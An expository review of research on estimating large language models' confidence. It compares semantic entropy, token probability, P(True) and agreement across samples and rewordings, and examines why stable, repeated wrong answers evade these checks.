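In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) sort methods for estimating a model's confidence into four classes. Three use the model's output: its token probabilities, its stated confidence, and the similarity in meaning between several sampled answers. The fourth uses the model's internal workings.

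Token probabilities and agreement across samples measure nearly the same thing when answers are short and sampled at a temperature of 1. They diverge for long answers, because a model can express the same answer in many token sequences, each with a low probability.

Neither measure shows what happens under another wording:

| | First wording | Second wording | Agreement across samples | Agreement across rewordings, with greedy decoding |
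|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure, but the wording decides | Florence 95% | Rome 95% | High | None |
| Unsure, with a steady favourite | Florence 17%, every other city less | Florence 17%, every other city less | Low | Full |

A favourite guess can produce the pattern in the second row.

A model's stated confidence can differ from both its accuracy and its agreement across rewordings, because the model generates that statement like any other text. In an example from Shorinwa and colleagues' survey, a model gives the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica, says it is "100% confident", and is wrong. In another, GPT-4o mini names a cookbook by Jamie Feldman, who is probably fictional. When asked how confident it is, it apologises and names a different book, which someone else wrote.

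### From self-assessment to agreement

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues studied whether models can predict their own correctness. In one method, they show a model a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true or false (as described by Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, 2025). The model's confidence is the probability it gives to "True", called P(True).

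Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) instead sampled several answers, grouped them by meaning, and measured how widely they spread over the groups. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) applied this measure, semantic entropy, to detecting hallucinations. In its simplest form, with $p(m)$ as the share of samples that have meaning $m$, it is:

$$H=-\sum_m p(m)\ln p(m)$$

Suppose ten samples contain "Florence" four times, "Florence, Italy" three times, "He was born in Florence" twice and "Rome" once. If each string counts as a separate answer, the entropy is 1.28, which suggests the model is very unsure. If the answers are grouped by meaning, nine are Florence and one is Rome, and the entropy drops to 0.33. Entropy also reflects how the remaining answers are spread, which simple agreement does not. Five answers of Florence and five of Rome give 0.69, while five of Florence and one each of five other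 cities give 1.50, although agreement is 50% in both cases. If all ten answers are the same wrong city, the entropy is zero, so it can't be used to detect the error.

In *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues (2023) used rewordings to predict accuracy. They wrote between 3 and 10 rewordings by hand for each of the 16 types of question in PopQA, for a total of more than 118,000 questions. Five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters answered by greedy decoding. To measure agreement, they converted the answers into embeddings and averaged the similarity of all pairs, so "politician" and "German politician" scored 0.70 instead of counting as a mismatch.

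Types of question with higher agreement generally had higher accuracy. This is probably partly because some types have fewer possible answers. There are few colours or sports, so guesses about them match and are right more often than guesses about film directors. Religion was an exception in every model, with high agreement but fairly low accuracy. However, the three models with higher agreement overall were less accurate, on average, than the other two.

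### The consistency hypothesis

Methods based on sampling assume that right answers resemble the other samples more than wrong answers do. Xiao and colleagues call this the consistency hypothesis and state it in three versions:

- Sim-Correct: a right answer is more similar to the other right answers than a wrong answer is.
- Sim-Separate: right answers are more similar to each other than wrong answers are to each other.
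- Sim-Any: a right answer is more similar to all the other samples than a wrong answer is.

Only Sim-Any is useful to someone who doesn't know which answers are right. The versions can give different results for the same question. In this example about Dante's birthplace, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they name the same city and 0 otherwise:

| Ten samples | Sim-Correct | Sim-Separate | Sim-Any |
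|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Florence, 6 different wrong cities | Holds (1 against 0) | Holds (1 against 0) | Holds (0.33 against 0) |
| 6 Florence, 4 Rome | Holds (1 against 0) | Fails (1 against 1) | Holds (0.56 against 0.33) |
| 4 Florence, 6 Rome | Holds (1 against 0) | Fails (1 against 1) | Fails (0.33 against 0.56) |

With one-word answers, Sim-Correct can't fail, because a wrong answer never matches a right one. It is a meaningful test only for longer answers, where a wrong answer can partly match a right one.

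For each version, Xiao and colleagues used a one-sided t-test, with a significance level of 0.05, to check whether the similarities for right answers had a higher mean than those for wrong answers. One question often gives too little data, so they also split each dataset into random groups of questions, pooled the similarities within each group, and counted how many groups passed the test.

The researchers used eight datasets: three for question answering (CoQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions), two for summarising news articles, and three for translating requests into SQL, a database language. For each item, they drew 30 samples, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5.

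On all eight datasets, average similarity was higher for right answers than for wrong ones under all three versions, with the largest difference for Sim-Correct. The evidence for the hypothesis was weaker for small groups of questions. On Natural Questions, at least 60% of groups passed the test for Sim-Any only when they contained more than five questions on average. The evidence was also weaker on two of the SQL datasets for a model with extra training on SQL requests, possibly because that training made its wrong answers less varied.

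The test probably makes the hypothesis look somewhat stronger than it is. In question answering, Xiao and colleagues counted a sample as right if it shared enough words with the reference answer, so right answers were bound to share words with each other. The 435 pairs made from thirty samples also aren't independent, because each sample appears in 29 of them. And at a temperature of 1.5, a model sometimes produces text that is wrong and unlike its other samples, which strengthens the link between similarity and correctness. Sampling at several temperatures did give larger differences than sampling at 0.25 alone.

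Xiao and colleagues then used Sim-Any to predict which answers were right, scoring each answer by its average similarity to the other samples. These are the AUROC values for their best version of the score and two alternatives:

| Dataset | Similarity to other samples | Token probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| CoQA (questions about a supplied passage) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
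| Spider (requests to translate into SQL) | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

TriviaQA is the closest of the three to a test of stored facts. An AUROC of 0.80 means that agreement would rank a random right answer below a random wrong one about one time in five. Xiao and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.20 on TriviaQA for an older method that measures how far an answer lies from the others. A result that far below 0.5 suggests that they read the method's scores in the wrong direction, and reversing them would give 0.80 too.

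### High agreement on hard questions

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. The participants drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. The correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, but weak to moderate, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

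On the science questions, the largest model's answers agreed most across rewordings, but it was no more accurate than the mid-sized one. The last column below shows values converted from Ding's correlations using the formula for Spearman's correlation, ignoring ties.

| Model | Average agreement | Right | Wrong when agreement was at least 80% | ECE | Correlation | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
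| GPT-4.1-nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 52% | 36% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 79% | 58% | 28% | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 48% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the science questions, and its most common answer was wrong on 48% of those (95% interval 40% to 56%). Because the participants hadn't recorded the exact model versions, Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than the middle model (89% against 82%), but both were right 48% of the time.

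The error rate varies by model and task, and can be lower than 48%. Ding also tested three Claude models on 48 of the science questions, with ten samples each. When agreement was at least 80%, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time. Sonnet's correlation was 0.74, close to the highest possible, although the sample was small. Some of the questions also appear ambiguous or mislabelled, so a few of the confident answers marked wrong may be right.

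Ding's results on mathematics are closer to those of Xiao and colleagues than the word "weak" suggests. The correlations, from 0.31 to 0.59, imply AUROC values of roughly 0.74 to 0.87, while Xiao and colleagues' tests gave 0.76 to 0.85. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* and reported an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85. Much of the apparent conflict between Ding's study and that of Xiao and colleagues therefore comes from the choice of measure, and most of the rest comes from the science questions.

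*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a much stronger link between agreement and accuracy on two mathematics tests and one logic puzzle test. Somers' D was 0.68 to 0.92, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.96. But that calculation included the least common answers as well as the most common, and rare answers are easy to separate from the rest because they are usually wrong. Ding scored only the most common answer to each question, which is the one a user would see.

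### Shuffling the answer options

Ding also tested whether a model that kept choosing option C was responding to C's content or its position. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini answered 48 science questions in the original order and in two random orders, 50 times each. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's for 35%. Both models chose D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained.

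The smaller model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were so few questions that the intervals overlap. But the test shows how 50 samples can agree for a reason unrelated to the question. Every sample of the original prompt has the options in the same order, so more samples would repeat the effect of that order instead of exposing it.

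Zhang and colleagues studied the same problem by simulating samples. They gave each question its own set of preferred answers, estimated from other participants' runs, and otherwise drew the samples independently. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of GPT-4.1's agreement on wrong answers to the science questions, and 59% to 78% on the mathematics questions. If a model has an 85% chance of choosing a particular wrong option, agreement on that option will be about 85% whether the model is sampled 20 times or 2,000.

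### Do other confidence scores work better?

Ding compared agreement with P(True) and with the model's stated confidence on 50 science questions. Agreement had the highest correlation with correctness, at 0.31, followed by stated confidence at 0.21 and P(True) at 0.19, but the intervals are too wide to rank the three reliably. On the mathematics questions, Ding could extract a usable number for stated confidence in only 3 of 50 cases. On Xiao and colleagues' much larger datasets, similarity between samples did better than token probability and P(True) every time.

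Token probability seems to help even less in choosing between several answers to one question. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports no particular correlation between probability and correctness among repeated samples of one prompt. At low temperatures, a simple majority vote picked correct answers more often than a vote weighted by probability. This is compatible with the AUROC of 0.74 that Xiao and colleagues found on TriviaQA, because they pooled answers to different questions. A model can give higher probabilities to its answers on easy questions even if it doesn't rank the right answer to a hard question above the wrong ones.

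Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, using eight models and five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. None of the 280 combinations did significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

Althoubi also ran two sizes of Qwen3 with thinking switched on and off, which leaves the parameters unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with thinking on. For the 8-billion-parameter version on GPQA, the probability of a match rose from 65% to 77%. In that version, a higher token probability for the answer predicted a right answer with thinking off but a wrong answer with it on. A tester therefore can't assume that a confidence threshold set in one mode works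 in the other.

### More consistent models, more mistakes?

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured a different kind of agreement, between what a model produces and how it later judges its own work. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. In another, it writes an example of a concept, then judges whether the example is valid. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 12 such tests on 10 models from five companies.

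They compared the results with a collection of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed as real errors. For each model and medical concept, they calculated how often the model repeated the mistakes, $Y$, its accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions, $A$, and its consistency, $C$. They then fitted:

$$\operatorname{logit}E[Y]=\beta_0+\beta_1A+\beta_2C$$

A model with a consistency score 0.1 higher had about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake (estimated $\beta_2 = 1.116$). The result was still significant, though less clearly (p = 0.036), after accounting for all the observations coming from only ten models.

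The link disappeared in comparisons of concepts within each model. The coefficient fell to 0.147, with a standard error of 0.334, so the data are compatible with no link or with a moderate one in either direction. A hospital choosing between models might learn something from the overall result, but it couldn't use a model's consistency on a concept to predict where that model would make mistakes.

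One possible explanation is that some models approve almost anything. They would accept their own examples and so look consistent, and they might also accept poor medical reasoning. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency. The link also became much weaker when they removed one test, in which the model judges an answer that it supported with incomplete reasoning. Incomplete advice is a common mistake in the medical collection.

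Their tests concern general concepts and explicitly exclude single facts, so they provide little evidence about whether a birthplace is correct when a model gives it consistently across rewordings. Agreement across rewordings also doesn't reliably identify the more accurate model. *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering* tested models with 3.8 to 235 billion parameters and found that agreement across equivalent questions was "not uniquely related to model size and accuracy".

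### Do methods for finding unknown facts agree with each other?

Some methods turn a confidence score into a verdict on whether the model knows the answer. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared six of them on multiple-choice questions:

- Two apply a threshold to a score, either the token probability or the model's stated confidence.
- One trains a separate program to reach a verdict from the model's internal states.
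- Two ask the model a follow-up question: whether its answer was correct, or whether it needs more information.
- One adds "none of the above" to the options and treats that choice as a sign that the model doesn't know.

The methods often contradicted each other. In the worst case, two of them gave the same verdict, accept or reject, on only 7% of the questions for the same model, Mistral-7B. Verdicts decided by coin toss would match on about half. Zhao and colleagues set the thresholds using a separate set of questions, and some were as high as 0.98 or as low as 0.01. Part of the conflict therefore comes from where the thresholds were set, and two methods might rank questions similarly while disagreeing about most verdicts.

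Each method also gave inconsistent verdicts. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the answer options on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the verdict for Mistral-7B changed on 7% to 37% of the questions, depending on the method. Many of these changes didn't show up in overall scores. The method that asks the model whether its answer was correct found unknown answers about equally well before and after small changes to the prompt, but it rejected different questions.

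The verdict on whether a model knows a fact can stay the same even when the model's answer changes. When Zhao and colleagues put one solved example before each question, the token-probability method gave the same verdict on 99% of the questions for Mistral-7B. But among the questions it marked as known both times, the model chose the same answer only 68% of the time. Each question has one right option, so at least one of the two answers was wrong in the remaining 32%. A tester can catch such cases by comparing the answers as well as the verdicts.

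### Do rewordings add anything to repeated samples?

Most of this evidence, including the work on semantic entropy and the consistency hypothesis, Ding's correlations and Althoubi's comparisons, comes from repeated samples of one wording. The multilingual study and Rabinovich and colleagues varied the question itself, while Ding's shuffling test and Zhao and colleagues changed the prompt but not the question.

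Rewordings are most likely to help when repeated samples of a single wording all give the same answer. Suppose a model gives the same answer in all 20 samples for each of 100 questions, and is right on 70 of them. Agreement across samples is then 100% for every question, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.5. The tester then tries four more wordings of each question. The answer stays the same across all of them for 60 of the 70 questions the model got right and 15 of the 30 it got wrong. Of these unchanged answers, 80% are right, compared with 40% of the others, and the AUROC rises to 0.68. If right and wrong answers stayed the same at the same rate, the extra wordings would add nothing.

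Models change their answers often enough to make such a test possible. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that only a minority of the models tested consistently chose the same option for a question and its five rewordings. In Ding's shuffling test, some answers were also unstable despite very high agreement across samples. Neither result shows that the unstable answers were wrong more often, as they would have to be for agreement to predict accuracy.

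Rabinovich and colleagues put both kinds of agreement into one model for predicting whether an answer is right:

$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{right})=\alpha_c+\beta_c\ln V+\gamma_cR+\delta_cS$$

Here $c$ is the type of question, $V$ is monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, $R$ is agreement across rewordings, and $S$ is agreement across ten samples of the original wording at a temperature of 0.5. The coefficient $\gamma_c$ measures what $R$ adds when the other three are held constant. Rabinovich and colleagues report that the combined model predicts correctness much better than their baselines. But popularity, question type and repeated samples could account for much of that improvement, so the result isn't evidence that rewordings improve the prediction.

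A direct test would fit the model with and without $R$ and compare the AUROC on new questions. It should also use the same number of answers per question for each method. Ten rewordings with one sample each require as many answers as ten samples of one wording, but differences among the answers to the rewordings could come from either the wording or chance. Taking three samples for each of four wordings would let a tester separate the two effects, using 12 answers per question.

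## When does a model give the same wrong answer under every wording?

A model that gets a fact wrong under every wording can either repeat the same wrong answer or give a different wrong answer each time.

| Answers to five wordings of the Dante question | Right under any wording? | Share giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rome, Rome, Rome, Rome, Rome | No | 100% |
| Rome, Naples, Milan, Pisa, Siena | No | 20% |

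A model that is wrong under every wording may repeat one wrong answer or give different ones. If it names a different city each time, a user without a reference answer can see that something is wrong, but a repeated answer looks like knowledge. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) found that 36% of errors stayed wrong under every prompt tried. That figure isn't a count of repeated wrong answers, because a test that records only right or wrong can include cases where the wrong answer changed.

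### Sixteen matching answers to one question

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted errors that are stable across samples. Their procedure had four steps:

1. The model answered each question once by greedy decoding. A grader model, Llama-3.1-70B, compared the answer with the reference answer, and the researchers dropped refusals.
2. For each wrong answer, the model answered the same question 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5.
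3. A program checked which of the 16 answers had the same meaning, by testing whether each implied the other.
4. The researchers called the error stable if all 16 answers matched, and varying if any of them differed.

The test used trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. The nine models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and had between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that changed with the wording, but the number of errors that stayed the same across wordings held about level or rose slightly.

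Sixteen matching answers is a strict requirement, and the temperature affects how many errors meet it. If a model gives Rome a probability of 90% and Florence 10% at a temperature of 1, all 15 samples would be Rome about 21% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, and all 15 would then be Rome about 83% of the time. The same error would therefore usually count as varying in a study that samples at 1 and as stable in one that samples at 0.5.

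A steady number of stable errors also doesn't mean that the same questions stay wrong. A larger model might correct some of a smaller model's stable errors, but consistently give one wrong answer to other questions where the smaller model gave several. Together, these changes could leave the total about the same.

Taking more samples would mostly repeat these errors. When Zhang and colleagues ran their simulation for five Qwen and Gemma models, a model's fixed preferences on each question accounted for essentially all of the agreement on wrong answers.

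### Why the usual warning signs fail

Tan and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could tell wrong answers from right ones. They did this twice for each of four models, once with only varying errors as the wrong answers and once with only stable errors. These are the AUROC values for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions:

| Method | Varying errors | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
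| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Small network trained on the model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across all four models and both question sets, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on varying errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on stable ones.

Most of this collapse follows from the definition, because an error that never varies has a semantic entropy of zero. A right answer can then at best tie with a stable error, and it ranks below one whenever its own samples vary. If a share $s$ of the right answers also have zero entropy, and ties count as half, then:

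$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{s}{2}$$

This formula gives an AUROC of 0.46 if 92% of the right answers were perfectly stable. Tan and colleagues computed entropy from ten samples, so the AUROC could be slightly above 0.5 where those ten varied a little more than the 15 used to select the errors.

The results for the other methods are more informative, because the definition doesn't force them to fail. Token probability fell to 0.63, so the model gave its stable errors nearly as much probability as its right answers. The network trained on internal states did best, but it needs training questions with known answers. Training it on one set of questions and testing it on the other also lowered its score on stable errors from 0.79 to 0.73.

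Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found a similar pattern when they changed the prompt instead of sampling repeatedly. For each of 16 models, they averaged each of four scores meant to detect false answers, then tested whether the averages differed between right and wrong answers and between stable and unstable ones. Over three sets of questions, right and wrong answers differed significantly in 6 of 12 tests, and stable and unstable answers in 11 of 12. On TruthfulQA, all four scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers, but none did between right and wrong ones. Averaging hides how well a score works on individual questions, as they acknowledge, so the scores may be more useful than these tests suggest.

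### Fewer errors, but a larger stable share

It might seem that stable errors make agreement less trustworthy as models improve. Suppose a small and a large model each answer 100 questions, and both make five stable errors:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 40 | 15 |
| Stable errors | 5 | 5 |
| Stable right answers | 45 | 80 |
| Share of errors that are stable | 12.5% | 33% |
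| Chance that a stable answer is wrong | 5/50 = 10% | 5/85 = 5.9% |

A third of the large model's errors are stable, compared with an eighth of the small model's. But a stable answer from the large model is more likely to be right, because the large model gives more stable right answers. With 80 of them, it would have to make about nine stable errors before its stable answers were as likely to be wrong as the small model's.

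Suppose a user accepts every stable answer and looks up all the others. With the small model, the user looks up 50 answers and catches 35 errors. With the large model, the user looks up 15 and catches 10. The large model saves the user 35 lookups, but the user accepts five false answers either way.

### Counting stable errors across rewordings

Tan and colleagues used one wording per question, so some of the stable errors they found might disappear when the wording changes. Elazar and colleagues' earlier tests of BERT suggest that many wouldn't, since even on facts that BERT never got right, it gave the same answer to both wordings in almost half of the pairs. But agreement within pairs doesn't show how many facts got the same wrong answer under every wording.

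Ganesh and colleagues come closer to a full count. They gave 16 models from 2021 to 2024 the same multiple-choice questions under 10 to 50 versions of the prompt. They call an answer "prompt-agnostic" if two randomly chosen versions lead to the same choice at least 80% of the time, so with ten versions, one answer can differ from the rest. Most of their tests changed only the order of the options or the choice and order of the solved examples. For Wiki-FACTOR, in which a model picks the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, they used ten paraphrases.

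They show the shares of stable errors only in charts, but their tables are enough to work out a minimum. If a model makes the same choice under every version for a share $u$ of the questions, and its average accuracy is $a$, then the share of questions it gets right every time can't be more than $a$. At least $u-a$ of the questions must therefore get the same wrong choice every time. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, this gives:

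| Test | What changed | Same choice every time | Average accuracy | Same wrong choice every time, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Order of six solved examples | 82.9% | 39.3% | 43.5% |
| Med-HALT (medical questions) | Order of the options | 69.0% | 34.6% | 34.4% |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Wording | 57.7% | 48.4% | 9.3% |

Only the last row concerns rewordings. It shows that this model chose the same false continuation under all ten wordings for at least 9% of the passages, which is about 18% of its average number of errors. For the older Bloom-7.1B, the figure was at least 28% of the passages. The true figures could be much higher.

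A language model might also choose one continuation because it is more fluent, regardless of what the passage says. It would then make the same error under every wording without having a false belief. On the other hand, Ganesh and colleagues didn't check whether the paraphrases kept the meaning, and faulty ones probably made the models' choices look less stable than they were.

Multiple choice limits how much wrong answers can vary, so these figures don't apply to open questions. A proper repeat of the study by Tan and colleagues would ask open questions under several checked rewordings, take several samples of each, and compare the wrong answers by meaning. It would also show whether errors that persist across rewordings become more or less common as models get larger, which the single-wording counts can't show.

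### Wrong answers coincide more often after reasoning

Althoubi compared Qwen3's wrong answers with thinking on and off by using a measure called the collision index. If a model gives $w$ wrong answers to a problem, and $k_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$, the formula can be written as:

$$\frac{1}{w(w-1)}\sum_a k_a(k_a-1)$$

This gives the chance that two of the $w$ wrong answers, drawn at random, are the same. If a model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets five wrong, answering 12 three times and 15 twice, the index is $(3\times2+2\times1)/(5\times4)=0.4$. If all five wrong answers were 12, it would be 1. Being right more often doesn't in itself raise the index, because right answers don't enter the calculation.

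Althoubi drew eight answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6 and averaged the index over problems with at least two wrong answers:

| Test | 8 billion parameters: off | On | 32 billion parameters: off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA (science, four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
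| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects, ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index was higher with thinking on in all ten comparisons, but the averages for the two modes cover different problems. With thinking on, the smaller model made at least two errors on only 25 of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 117 with thinking off. Those 25 are probably the hardest, and the model might be more likely to repeat one particular mistake on hard problems. So Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. The index was still higher with thinking on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.12.

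Thinking also made errors less common. The average share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. A user therefore sees fewer wrong answers, but is less likely to catch the remaining ones by repeating the question. When Althoubi switched thinking on for the smaller model, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four tests combined.

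These results come from mathematics and multiple choice, and may not carry over to recalled facts. A model that makes the same mistake partway through a mathematics problem on each attempt will reach the same wrong number, but recalling a birthplace involves few steps where a repeated mistake could make the wrong answers agree. All ten comparisons also use only one wording per problem. To measure the effect across rewordings, a tester could pool the wrong answers to several wordings of one question and compute the same index.

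### Where stable errors come from

Tan and colleagues suggest that stable errors may come from misconceptions in the training text and biases from later training, but they didn't test this. Ganesh and colleagues add outdated and partial information as possible causes. Four kinds of cause are easy to illustrate, but an example rarely proves that the suggested cause is right.

The training text may repeat a misconception. One question in TruthfulQA is about the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. The reference answer is Claudette Colvin, who refused nine months before Rosa Parks did. Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently chose Rosa Parks. Ganesh and colleagues searched the web for a likely reason and suggest that the model learned the popular version of the story. In a case like this, the model probably has stored a false answer and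 can produce it under many prompts.

A model may also repeat a wrong answer because the fact has changed since its training text was written. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back in 2022. A model trained on text from 2021 would probably answer "Nur-Sultan" however the question was worded. That answer was right in 2021, and asking in more ways would not reveal that it is now out of date.

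Similar names can lead a model to the wrong fact. In Elazar and colleagues' tests, BERT named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger under three wordings. Microsoft had a product called MSN Messenger, so BERT may have confused the two. Every rewording keeps the word "Messenger", so the same confusion can occur each time.

Finally, a model can repeat a wrong answer because that answer is its default guess. When Fierro and Søgaard tested multilingual BERT in Japanese, for example, it looked fairly consistent partly because it kept repeating one common wrong token. A model can do this without having stored anything false about the particular subjects.

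Testers can look for signs of each cause. If the answer is a favourite guess, the model often gives it even when testers remove the subject from the question. An outdated answer should have been correct at an earlier date. If the model has confused two names, its answer should be right for the other name. If a misconception is common in training text, models from other companies should often repeat it.

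Some apparent stable errors come from flaws in the question or the reference answer. One TruthfulQA question asks for people "from America" who won the Nobel Prize for Physics. The reference answer is Richard Feynman and Albert Michelson, but Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently chose Feynman and Enrico Fermi. Ganesh and colleagues explain the reference answer by saying that Michelson was born in the United States, but he was born in Prussia and moved to the United States as a child. Fermi was an Italian citizen when he won the prize and became an American later. The model's choice is wrong if citizenship at the time of the prize counts, but that criterion isn't in the question. Another question asks for the most interesting man in the world. The reference answer is that people would disagree, but the model consistently named the actor who played a character with that title in a series of advertisements.

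### Certain and wrong despite knowing the answer

A model that gives the same wrong answer under every wording may still know the right one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models sometimes give a false answer with high certainty even though they have the knowledge to answer correctly. Large models did this too. In models trained to follow instructions, certainty was a poorer guide to whether an answer was false, and methods that rely on uncertainty didn't fix these errors.

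Rewording a question could expose an error that repeated sampling of one wording can't, provided that one of the rewordings brings out the right answer. If a model answers "Rome" to all five wordings a tester tries but would have correctly answered "Florence" to a sixth, it gives the same wrong answer throughout the test and may still have stored the right one.

### Does a second model expose stable errors?

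If other models don't share a model's stable errors, a tester can find them by asking a different model. Tan and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. They conclude that stable errors rarely overlap between models.

Other studies found far more overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and up to ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even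 when they came from different companies.

These percentages answer different questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues counted only cases in which both models were wrong, while Llama may have answered many of Qwen's 100% stable errors correctly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that makes the difference clear. It starts from the cases in which at least one model is wrong and counts how often both give the same wrong answer:

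$$P(\text{same error}\mid\text{at least one wrong})=P(\text{both wrong}\mid\text{at least one wrong})\times P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{both wrong})$$

The 60% figure corresponds to the last factor alone. The 9.6% figure also depends on how often Llama was wrong and whether it repeated the error in every sample. Suppose Qwen makes 100 stable errors and Llama gets 60 of those questions right. If Llama gives Qwen's wrong answer to 60% of the other 40, they share 24 errors. If Llama repeats only 10 of those in every sample, the overlap is 10%. Both published figures could therefore be true of the same pair of models. Open questions also allow a wider range of wrong answers than multiple-choice questions do.

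Two models may often give the same wrong answer because one wrong option is more plausible than the others, rather than because the models share training text. If that option attracts 75% of all errors and the other two wrong options attract 12.5% each, two models that err independently will match on about 59% of the questions they both get wrong.

Several studies from 2026 also found shared errors in narrower fields:

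- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.
- *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems. On 172 of them, or 5.7%, all four gave the same wrong answer. If their errors were independent and equally common, each model would have to be wrong 49% of the time to produce that many.
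- Ding compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic in a small exploratory test. High-agreement errors fell on the same questions more often than they would have by chance.

The Colombian study also reports that on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, and interprets this to mean that the models collectively "know" the answer. This inference has the same weakness as the any-wording rule, because if 15 programs each picked at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

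A different model is still more useful than another sample from the same one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors in rough numerical estimates. The errors in two estimates correlated at 0.91 when they came from the same model and at 0.59 when they came from different models. If every pair of $n$ estimates has correlation $r$, averaging them reduces the error as much as this many independent estimates would:

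$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

By this measure, thirty estimates from different models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent estimates, and thirty from one model to about 1.1. Asking a second model therefore helps, but asking many more adds little.

How much a second model helps in checking a stable answer depends on how often it repeats the first model's errors. The large model has 80 stable right answers and five stable errors. If a second model gives the same answer in 90% of the cases where the first is right, they agree on 72 right answers. If the second model also repeats a tenth of the stable errors, only 0.7% of the agreed answers are wrong. If it repeats half, 3.4% are wrong, which is not much better than the 5.9% for the first model alone. Disagreement is also a useful warning, since 4.5 of the 12.5 disputed answers, or 36%, would be errors if the second model repeated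 a tenth of them.

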